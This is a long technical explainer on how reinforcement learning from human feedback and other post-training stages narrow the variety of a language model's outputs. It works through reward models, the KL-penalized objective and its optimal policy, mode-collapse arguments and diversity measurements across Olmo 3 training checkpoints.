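# How reinforcement learning from human feedback narrows what a model says, and the human labour behind it

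## How models are trained, before and with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains generative models, the programs that produce text or images on request, using people's judgments of their outputs. Raters, usually paid by the hour or the task, compare two or more outputs for the same request and mark the one they think is best. A second model learns to predict these choices, and developers then adjust the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts raters will prefer. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022, and developers have since used some version of it to train many leading language models.

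Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of several stages in training a model. Critics say it narrows what the model says. They say that after its first training a model blends smoothly between the patterns in its data, and that human feedback then trains it to give a few approved kinds of answer and refuse the rest. Some of what they describe could come from the other stages.

### Predicting the next word

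Training starts from a very large body of text, most of it from the web. For any stretch of that text the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text, an identity that Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, use as their starting point:

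p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

To generate text, software draws one token from the model's predicted distribution, appends it to the text and repeats (*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). A model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model.

Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Suppose that 70 per cent of the texts in the data continue a certain opening one way and 30 per cent another. If the model gives all its probability to the more common continuation, its loss is infinite each time the rarer one appears. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are exactly 0.7 and 0.3. More generally, the average loss equals a constant that depends on the data plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the data,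 which measures how much the two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they match. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions of its data, including rare continuations. Since most openings can continue in many ways, the model spreads its probability over a great many texts.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Few users would want the extra text. The comparison shows how much a model's range can shrink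 between the base model and the finished product, but not which stage of training was responsible, because Tülu 3 went through several.

### Two senses of interpolation

The idea of blending between patterns has a literal meaning for image generators. Many of them build a picture from a point in an internal space (a latent space), that is, from a list of numbers that the model decodes into pixels. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) uses "interpolation" for travelling between two known points in that space. The simplest route is a straight line,

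z(λ) = (1 − λ) z₀ + λ z₁, with λ running from 0 to 1,

and decoding the points along it gives a series of pictures that, when all goes well, change gradually from the first to the second. Straight lines have a defect. In a space of 100 dimensions with normally distributed coordinates, nearly all points lie at a distance of about 10 from the centre, but the midpoint between two of them lies at about 7, more than four standard deviations off. The generator has had almost no training there. Spherical interpolation avoids the problem by following an arc that keeps roughly the same distance throughout.

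How smoothly images change during interpolation varies from model to model. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) reports that content changes gradually along both straight lines and arcs. *NoiseDiffusion* (2024) describes how to interpolate between existing pictures by encoding both, interpolating, and removing the noise. It finds visible flaws when the pictures are natural images rather than images the model generated. *Smooth Diffusion* (2023) measured the latent space of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and found it clearly less smooth than that of a model designed for smoothness.

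*Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (Yue, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that complicates the critics' account. Its image generator learns only by reconstructing images, without any ratings. When the researchers moved between two points in the model's space, the output jumped suddenly from one class of image to the next, with hardly any hybrids. They argue that any model that turns random points into realistic pictures must behave this way, since otherwise it would produce unrealistic mixtures too often. Sharp boundaries between kinds of output can therefore come from fitting the data alone, so a boundary in a chatbot's behaviour is not evidence that raters caused it until someone has checked the base model for the same boundary.

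Text is harder to interpolate, because nothing lies halfway between two words. *SentenceMIM* (2020) used a model that gives each sentence a point in a latent space. When the point was moved away from the one for "thanks to modern medicine more couples are growing old together", one version of the model produced "thanks to modern cancer more are growing peaceful couples form". Marro and colleagues interpolated the input instead. They mixed the numerical codes that Llama 3 8B uses for "apples" and "bananas" in varying proportions and asked the model whether the resulting fruit was red. The probabilities moved smoothly from "yes" to "no". When asked for the fruit's most common colour, Llama 3 and some of the other models answered "green" for intermediate mixtures. The models tested included chat and instruction-following versions, such as Llama 2 13B Chat, so post-training (all the training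 that comes after the base model) does not remove this kind of continuity. However, a single sampled answer to the question about redness would still be a plain "yes" or "no".

When people apply the word to chatbots, they usually mean more loosely that the outputs blend patterns in the training data or lie between them. A sonnet about tax law would count, as would a reply that grants half of a doubtful request. Critics of RLHF mostly use this looser sense, and the experiments on the literal sense bear on it only indirectly.

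### One prompt through the pipeline

In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert compares two commercial models' answers to the request "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." Poem A rhymes neatly and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. Poem B has looser lines, a joke about a three-second memory and hopes of fresh flakes. RLHF is meant for cases like this, where neither answer is correct or incorrect. The votes, scores and probabilities below are invented, but the steps follow OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Lambert treats as the standard recipe.

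A base model might well answer the goldfish request with more requests, as if continuing a list of writing exercises. To prevent this, developers first train it further on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with example answers. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses the same next-token loss but counts only the tokens of the answers. For InstructGPT, it used about 10,000 examples, mainly written by people. For the goldfish prompt, a writer might supply one rhymed poem, and the model's probability would shift towards poems like it. Some variety can be lost at this stage, before raters compare any answers, because the writer shows only one answer when hundreds would be acceptable.

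The fine-tuned model now produces several answers to each prompt, among them A and B, and a rater says which is better. Early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no tie, so raters had to lean one way, while other interfaces offer five points with a tie in the middle. Most developers then keep only which answer was "chosen" and which was "rejected", so a rater who slightly prefers A's rhymes and one who can't stand B leave the same record. Raters also work from written instructions, which laboratories seldom publish. OpenAI did publish its instructions for InstructGPT, which gave pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were.

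Turning such records into scores takes a statistical formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Say that 73 of 100 raters choose poem A. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the formula puts A one point above B. Only the difference matters: scores of 1 and 0 mean the same as scores of 6 and 5.

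In practice few pairs get a hundred votes, and the developers want scores for poems that no rater has seen. They therefore train a reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison its loss is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

with x standing for the prompt. If the reward model currently scores A at 1 and B at 0, a rater who chose A contributes a loss of 0.31 and a rater who chose B a loss of 1.31. Training nudges the scores until the average over all comparisons is as low as it will go. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts.

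That single number loses a lot of information. Lambert lists tone, format, length and taste among the things it has to capture, along with the rater's culture and the interface on the rater's screen. The formula also can't represent a cycle, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. And if half the raters love A and hate B while the other half feel the opposite, the two poems get equal scores, just as they would if nobody cared.

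The last step is the reinforcement learning proper. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains the borrowed vocabulary: the language model is a "policy", and the tokens it produces are its actions. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the fine-tuned model from which it starts. Training looks for the π that makes the following as large as possible, averaged over prompts:

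(average of r(x, y) over answers y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over answers drawn from π, and the weight β sets the penalty for each unit of drift. Without this term, the policy could produce texts that the reward model scores highly but people find dreadful, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgements.

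Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the fine-tuned model produces each half the time. With scores of 1 and 0, the objective has the following values for three possible policies.

| Share of poem A | Average reward | KL from start | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

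With the weaker penalty, the best of these policies never writes poem B, although 27 raters in 100 preferred it. The best policy under the stronger penalty still writes B sometimes. For any β, an exact formula for the best possible policy gives each answer's final probability in terms of its starting probability and its reward.

In practice there are too many possible answers to list, so the software samples some, scores them with the reward model and makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT's training used 31,000 prompts for this step. According to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the procedure is unlikely to teach new behaviour, because it only reinforces what the model could already produce. Lambert holds a similar view of light post-training but thinks it is wrong for the compute-heavy reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. If RLHF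 mainly changes how likely each answer is, the model may still be able to produce the looser goldfish poems, but with low probability.

### Variants, and what else goes into a finished model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Its loss is −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]), which Lambert derives from the same objective of reward minus KL penalty. DPO usually uses a fixed collection of pairs, whereas RLHF scores new answers that the model generates during training.

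In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model makes the comparisons instead of people. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) criticizes RLAIF and RLHF as a single family of methods.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) cites DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a 2024 mathematics competition exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training that rewarded only correctness and format.

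Developers now combine these methods. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million fine-tuning examples, most of them written by other models such as GPT-4o, then on about a million preference pairs, and then with verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 went through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, then a final round that mixed verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences. Lambert reports that by 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models and merging their skills into one. Comparing a released chatbot with its base model therefore measures the combined effect of all its training stages. Only comparing checkpoints from just before and just after preference training isolates the effect of the ratings, and even that separation is imperfect, because a model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's answers probably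 picks up some of the preferences of GPT-4o's raters.

### Three claims in one

The critics' charge contains three claims, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the others.

1. Human feedback concentrates a model's probability on fewer kinds of answer.
2. Human feedback creates a sharp line between answering and refusing, with little in between.
3. The categories, meaning what counts as a good answer and what calls for a refusal, come from the raters and their instructions.

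Researchers can test the claim about concentration by drawing a few hundred goldfish poems from the same model before and after preference training and counting the different kinds of poem. A severe loss of variety is usually called mode collapse. This count doesn't measure refusals, since a model could write every poem in the same rhymed quatrains and never refuse a request, or write varied poems and refuse whenever a user mentions a pathogen.

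To test for a sharp line between helping and refusing, researchers need a series of requests that move in small steps from harmless to dangerous. The probability of a refusal might jump between neighbouring requests, or it might rise gradually while each reply still either helps fully or not at all. The apples and bananas followed the second pattern, which a study that records only one reply per request could mistake for the first. Researchers also need to test the base model, because Yue and colleagues found abrupt transitions without any feedback.

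The claim about raters concerns causes outside the model. The cleanest test would be to change the raters or their instructions and hold everything else fixed, which outsiders can rarely do. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe the reward model as the place where values enter the system, and note that developers had seldom released one or evaluated it rigorously.

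It is also somewhat unclear what it would mean for a category to "come from" a rater. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgment, serve as evidence, or have authority of their own. A rater who marks a refusal as the better reply because the instructions require it is applying the company's category. If the same rater prefers one poem to another because it rhymes, and no instruction mentions rhyme, the preference is the rater's own. Both marks go into the same reward model. Coyne recommends that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and decide the raters' role in each, instead of using a single pipeline for everything.

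## What the training objective implies about variety

Comparing the starting model with the optimal policy under the RLHF objective shows how much variety would remain if training worked perfectly. This comparison requires only algebra, and it partly tests the claim that human feedback concentrates a model's probability on fewer outputs.

### The best possible policy

For a single prompt, with π₀ again the starting model, r(y) the reward of answer y and β the penalty weight, the objective is

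Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sums run over all possible answers. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The expression under π(y) is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their total, Z, fixes that and gives

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term is constant, and the KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π\*. Its probability for each answer is the starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

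The derivation needs Z to be finite. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that this holds whenever the rewards have an upper limit. Physicists call the same expression the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Here β is the penalty weight, but physicists usually write β for its inverse, and some papers on language models follow them. Others write τ for the penalty weight, or λ for its inverse. All the values below are penalty weights, so a smaller β means a weaker pull towards the starting model.

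Suppose the starting model gives answer A 60 per cent of the time and answer B 40 per cent, and 55 per cent of raters prefer B to A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Training multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(0.20/β).

| β | Odds of B multiplied by | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 97% |
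| 0.01 | about 500 million | over 99.9999% |

A was originally the model's more common answer, and 45% of raters preferred it. At β = 0.05 it almost disappears, and at β = 0.01 it would appear about once in 350 million answers.

### Small majorities become large ones

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state this pattern as a general result. If a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, the best policy gives that answer a probability proportional to

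π₀(y) · p^(1/β),

and the other answer gets its own starting probability times (1 − p)^(1/β). The proof has two steps. A reward model that fits the votes exactly has a reward gap equal to the log of the odds p/(1 − p), and substituting that gap into the formula for π\* raises the odds to the power 1/β. DPO has the same optimum, so the result covers it too.

If β = 1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, it would produce the two answers in proportion to the votes. The goldfish poem that 73 of 100 raters chose would appear 73 per cent of the time. But Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to between the 10th and the 100th power. At β = 0.1, an 80 to 20 split becomes 99.9999 per cent against 0.0001.

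Their result extends to more than two answers, provided the raters' preferences fit a single set of scores. One of their examples asks for the best way to reduce income inequality. In the invented data, 55 per cent of raters favour a higher minimum wage, 20 per cent education and training, 15 per cent a universal basic income and 10 per cent tax cuts for the wealthy. If the model is equally likely to give each answer at the start and β = 0.1, the formula gives the minimum wage answer a probability of 99.996 per cent, so a user who asked the question a thousand times would probably never see another answer.

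Whether this is bad depends on what the minority votes mean. If they are mistakes, sharpening removes errors as a majority vote would, which Slocum and colleagues acknowledge. In the Anthropic preference data they used for training, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to noise. But the formula does not distinguish careless clicks from considered political views.

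When people only slightly prefer one of two synonyms, how often the best policy uses it depends on β. If the two start out equally likely and the vote is 52 to 48, then under the formula the policy uses the preferred synonym 69 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.97 per cent at β = 0.01. A vote of exactly 50 to 50 leaves the starting proportions unchanged. Slocum and colleagues write that the best policy would use one synonym nearly all the time even when a person has no strong preference, but this fits only the lower end of the usual range of β.

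They also name the KL penalty as the cause of the loss of variety, even though a weaker penalty makes that loss worse. They argue that the penalty combines two terms under one weight, β. The entropy term rewards the policy for spreading its probability, and the cross-entropy term rewards it for producing text that is likely under the starting model. A developer who raises β to keep more variety therefore also ties the model more closely to its starting distribution, including the parts that training was supposed to improve. The reward causes the sharpening, and the penalty at its usual strength is too weak to counteract it.

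### Covering every peak or settling on one

A different explanation starts from the term KL(π ‖ π\*) in the rearranged objective. KL divergence isn't symmetric. This term, called the reverse KL, averages log[π(y)/π\*(y)] over answers that the model produces. The forward KL, KL(π\* ‖ π), averages log[π\*(y)/π(y)] over answers drawn from the target. *MaD-RL* (2026) notes that the forward KL becomes infinite if the target contains an answer that the model never produces, and the reverse KL becomes infinite if the model produces an answer that the target excludes.

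Suppose that a target has 49 per cent rhymed goldfish poems, 49 per cent free verse and 2 per cent clumsy mixtures of the two, and that a very crude model can learn only the two distributions in this table.

| Model | Rhymed | Free verse | Clumsy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Spread | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Minimizing the forward KL selects the spread model, although a third of its poems are clumsy, while minimizing the reverse KL selects the narrow one, which almost never writes free verse. Textbooks therefore call the forward KL "mode covering" and the reverse KL "mode seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. The next-token loss of base training and supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL towards the data, while RLHF minimizes a reverse KL towards π\*. This difference does not by itself show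 that RLHF narrows models because of the direction of its KL.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that this intuition doesn't transfer well to large models. The two directions give different results in the table only because the model is too crude to learn the 49–49–2 split. If it could, both divergences would be zero there, and minimising either would produce that split. Lambert adds that the intuition can reverse for a model with several peaks. In his account of forgetting, the forward KL pulls probability away from an old peak to cover a new target, whereas the reverse KL shifts the nearest peak towards the target and leaves the old one in place.

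For a flexible model, then, what matters is whether π\* itself has several peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues examine this by comparing any two answers under π\*, which makes Z cancel:

log[π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂)] = log[π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β.

If two answers start out equally likely, a small difference in reward can become an enormous difference in probability. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the better answer ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely. If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities does not change, whatever β is. If both the starting probabilities and the rewards differ, there can be one value of β at which the two answers become equally likely. For answers A and B, that value is about 0.5. Above it, the model more often gives the answer that started out more likely, and below it, the answer with the higher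 reward.

From these cases GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common settings specify a target with a single peak. Even a model with unlimited computing power and perfect optimization would collapse, because collapse is the correct solution to the problem it was set. The later conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) puts this a little more cautiously, describing targets that tend to concentrate on a single region of high reward, which can contain many different wordings.

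The two ways of reaching a single peak have different implications for critics of RLHF. When rewards differ and β is small, training removes variety that the starting model had. When rewards are equal, π\* has one dominant answer only if the starting model already strongly favoured that answer, and training fails to correct the imbalance. The form of the objective also allows a varied result. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward that is positive for outputs the starting model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. With that reward, the best policy matches a two-peaked target exactly. Rewards fitted to raters' preferences have no such correction built in.

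GX-Chen and colleagues also tested the equal-reward case on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, by asking it for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarding both answers equally. Over a range of penalty weights and random seeds, all but one run collapsed to a single number. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start. Their argument only partly explains this result. With equal rewards, π\* has the same ratio of 1s to 2s for every β and every seed, so it cannot explain why the runs ended differently. The training procedure probably contributed to the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this reading. It analyses the course of training under idealized conditions and attributes the loss of equally good outcomes to maximizing average reward itself, where others had blamed weak regularization or too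 little exploration.

### Rare answers and impossible ones

The same formula also seems to support the opposite conclusion. If β is above zero, the starting model gave y some probability and y's reward is finite, then every factor in π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z is positive. The best policy therefore gives some probability to every answer that the starting model could produce, a property called full support. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use a result of this kind as a defence against mode collapse. They study a game in which one model inserts errors into mathematical reasoning and another learns to detect them, and their KL penalty leaves every possible action with some probability.

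If a policy never gives a certain answer, shifting a tiny probability ε onto that answer lowers the average reward by at most a fixed multiple of ε. It also lowers the penalty by roughly β · ε · log(1/ε), which is the larger change once ε is small enough. Giving an excluded answer a small enough probability therefore always improves the policy slightly.

The two goldfish poems, with scores of 1 and 0, show how little probability a lower-scoring answer can keep. At β = 0.1 the best policy still writes the less popular poem, but only about once in 22,000 attempts. This satisfies both the theorem and the definition of mode collapse, which concerns concentration and doesn't require any probability to reach zero. GX-Chen and colleagues are describing the size of the probabilities, and Juneja and colleagues are describing whether they are zero.

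A researcher who draws a few hundred samples can't distinguish an answer with a probability of 1 in 22,000 from one the model is unable to give. Full support means that the model can still produce the poem, and that a different prompt might make it common again. This doesn't help a user who asks once and accepts the first answer.

### When the model cannot reach the target

GX-Chen and colleagues mostly consider models flexible enough to learn π\*. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) studies what happens when a model isn't flexible enough to do so. The reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

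Without a penalty, a model that always gives the same valid answer scores as well as a model that gives all of them. The KL penalty breaks this tie. Since all valid answers have the same reward, π\* keeps them in their starting proportions. As β shrinks, π\* approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with the invalid answers deleted and the remaining probabilities rescaled. In theory, then, a pass-or-fail reward does not reduce variety among the valid answers.

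But the network may be unable to represent the filtered model. To match it, the network has to adjust its probabilities at every token so that all the valid continuations keep their proper shares. Repeating one memorized answer only requires a high probability for one token at each position. When β is small, the objective favours whichever reachable policy gives valid answers most often, even by a small margin, and a policy that repeats a memorized valid answer does so very often.

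Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One policy is valid 93 per cent of the time and spreads its valid answers almost exactly as the filtered model does. Another is valid 98 per cent of the time but gives the same output 88 per cent of the time. His numbers imply that the second, less varied policy scores higher on the training objective once β, the weight of the penalty, falls below about 0.064, which is inside the range that Slocum and colleagues describe as typical.

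Dymetman then trained a small model on sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence counted as valid if its first and last digits matched. The model's choice of last digit could depend only on the middle one, so it couldn't match the last digit to the first directly, but it could still produce valid sequences by repeating digits. At β = 0.2 it gave 97 per cent of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it gave 97 per cent to 000 alone. The other six valid sequences, which together make up about half of the filtered model's output, had almost disappeared. The restriction didn't force this result, since Dymetman found other settings of the same model that came much closer to the filtered model. Those settings produced more invalid sequences, however, and training with this objective never selected them.

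A model with 27 possible outputs is much simpler than a chatbot, and Dymetman calls his conclusion a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. But he still found collapse at small β after lifting the restriction, when the model could represent the filtered model exactly. The path that training took caused this collapse, so a flexible network does not reliably prevent it. The result is at most suggestive for RLHF. The trade-off between average reward and distance from the starting model works the same way for any reward, but a reward model gives graded scores, which already distinguish between acceptable answers.

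### A preference for familiar text

So far, nothing has depended on what raters prefer. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that they tend to favour conventional answers over equally good but unusual ones. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and raters may carry this typicality bias into their comparisons.

To put this into the formula, Zhang and colleagues need a measure of how conventional a text is, and they use the logarithm of its probability under the base model. They write the reward as

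r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y),

plus a noise term that is the same for all answers to a prompt and so cancels. Here r_true is the real quality of the answer and α the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into π\* adds a factor of exp(α log π₀(y) / β), which is the same as π₀(y) raised to the power α/β. Combined with the π₀(y) that was there already, it gives

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

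When answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only π₀(y)^γ affects their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which shifts probability towards answers that were already likely. Two equally good answers that start at 60 and 40 per cent end at 69 and 31 if γ is 2, and at 98 and 2 if γ is 10. Without the bias, they would stay at 60 and 40. The bias therefore acts as a tiebreaker in jokes, stories and poems, where many answers are about equally good.

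The bias remains even with a perfect reward model, because such a model reproduces the raters' taste exactly. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove it either, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, because more data of the same kind only measures the same preference more precisely.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether α is positive using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings. The answers in each pair respond to the same prompt and have the same correctness score. Answers to which a base model assigns higher probability tend to have higher helpfulness scores. The estimate of α is 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. This is decent evidence of a bias, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, which may correlate with probability.

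It doesn't give a value for the exponent γ. The researchers estimated α as 0.57 from the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, α therefore has to be divided by 200, which makes γ about 1.03 when β is 0.1. Without that adjustment γ would be 6.7, which would be drastic. Both figures also assume that HelpSteer's rating scale matches the reward model's, which nobody has established.

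### From the formula to a trained model

The same difficulty with scales affects every number in this section. Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. Slocum and colleagues' exponent of 10 to 100 holds if the reward model's scores are exactly the log-odds of the raters' votes. A developer who rescales the rewards before training, or whose reward model is overconfident, gets a different exponent from the same β. The effect of β also depends on the starting model. In Dymetman's binary setting, reaching 90 per cent valid answers requires a β of 0.23 if a tenth of the starting model's answers are valid and 0.45 if half are. A published β alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a given chatbot narrowed.

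Training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and it works from samples, so rare answers may never be scored. As a result, a model can end up with more or less variety than the formula implies. Stopping early leaves it closer to its starting point, while the runs with 1s and 2s lost more variety than the formula implies. The loss function doesn't determine variety in supervised fine-tuning either, though its forward KL supposedly covers every peak. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuned models can be less or more varied than their target, depending on the model and the data. How much variety disappears in practice has to be measured in training experiments.

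The formula has little bearing on the critics' second claim, that human feedback draws a sharp line between answering and refusing, because it applies to one prompt at a time and doesn't describe how neighbouring prompts relate. Suppose that a series of requests runs from harmless to dangerous, that the reward for refusing minus the reward for helping rises steadily along it, and that the starting model would refuse half the time throughout. At β = 0.1, the share of refusals rises from 10 to 90 per cent as this reward gap moves from −0.22 to 0.22. At β = 1, the same rise takes a range ten times as wide. A weak penalty thus makes the transition steeper, but still gradual. Whether it seems abrupt to a user depends on how quickly the reward gap changes from one request to the next, which is determined by the ratings and by how the reward model generalizes.

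The formula doesn't favour extreme answers over intermediate ones either. A reply that explains the general chemistry but withholds the recipe is another y with its own reward. If raters like it best, a small β will concentrate the model's probability on that kind of compromise.

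## Training experiments: when variety is lost and how much

Robert Kirk, Ishita Mediratta and colleagues made an early and careful comparison of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They took a language model fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts and trained it further against a reward model, itself trained on human comparisons of such summaries. They measured variety before and after this further training, so their result concerns preference training, not post-training as a whole.

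The researchers measured variety within prompts by comparing several answers to the same request, and across prompts by comparing single answers to many different requests. If a model writes nearly the same goldfish poem every time but a very different poem about a whale, only its variety within prompts is low. If it also gives every animal poem the same hopeful last line, its variety across prompts is lower too.

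RLHF reduced variety in both wording and meaning for summaries. For general instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety, according to the literature review in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*.

### Counting kinds of answer

Counting distinct words or phrases isn't enough, because two poems can have no phrase in common and still say the same thing. Semantic measures try to get around this. A separate neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Semantic diversity is then

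D = 1 − (average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers).

A value of 0.32 is hard for most readers to interpret, so researchers often convert the same similarities into an "effective number of modes", also called the Vendi score. Sixteen identical answers score 1, sixteen unrelated answers score 16, and eight copies each of two unrelated poems score 2. Partial similarity gives fractional scores, so two texts with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.8, and two with a similarity of 0.9 score about 1.2. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities divided by the number of answers.

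Both measures depend on the same similarity scores from the embedding network, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

### Three routes from one base model

Researchers have disagreed about which stage of training causes the loss of variety. Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop at DPO, in story writing, while Dang and colleagues pointed to supervised fine-tuning, in reasoning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 family through every stage. Olmo 3's developers released checkpoints from each stage along with the training data.

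Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints: the base model, three from the Think line, three from the Instruct line and six RL-Zero models. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. On each of 15 tasks, which included summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions, the researchers drew 16 answers per prompt, usually for about 500 prompts. For the Think models, they measured only the final answers.

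The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, averaged over the tasks, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think line's variety fell to 38 per cent of the base model's during supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Later stages changed it little. Supervised fine-tuning can also restore variety. The Instruct line started from the Think line's fine-tuned checkpoint, and its variety rose to 62 per cent of the base model's during fine-tuning on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.

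DPO then removed more than a third of the Instruct model's remaining variety, but only about a tenth of the Think model's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model has collapsed, the chosen and rejected answers are both close to its usual answer, so DPO has little difference to learn from. They say only that the loss varies with the training data, as they did not change the data while holding everything else fixed. The shared checkpoint also makes the two model lines harder to compare.

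The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the Instruct model lost 53 points after DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO added 21 points and the final reinforcement learning stage removed 37. That stage rewarded correct answers and used no preference ratings.

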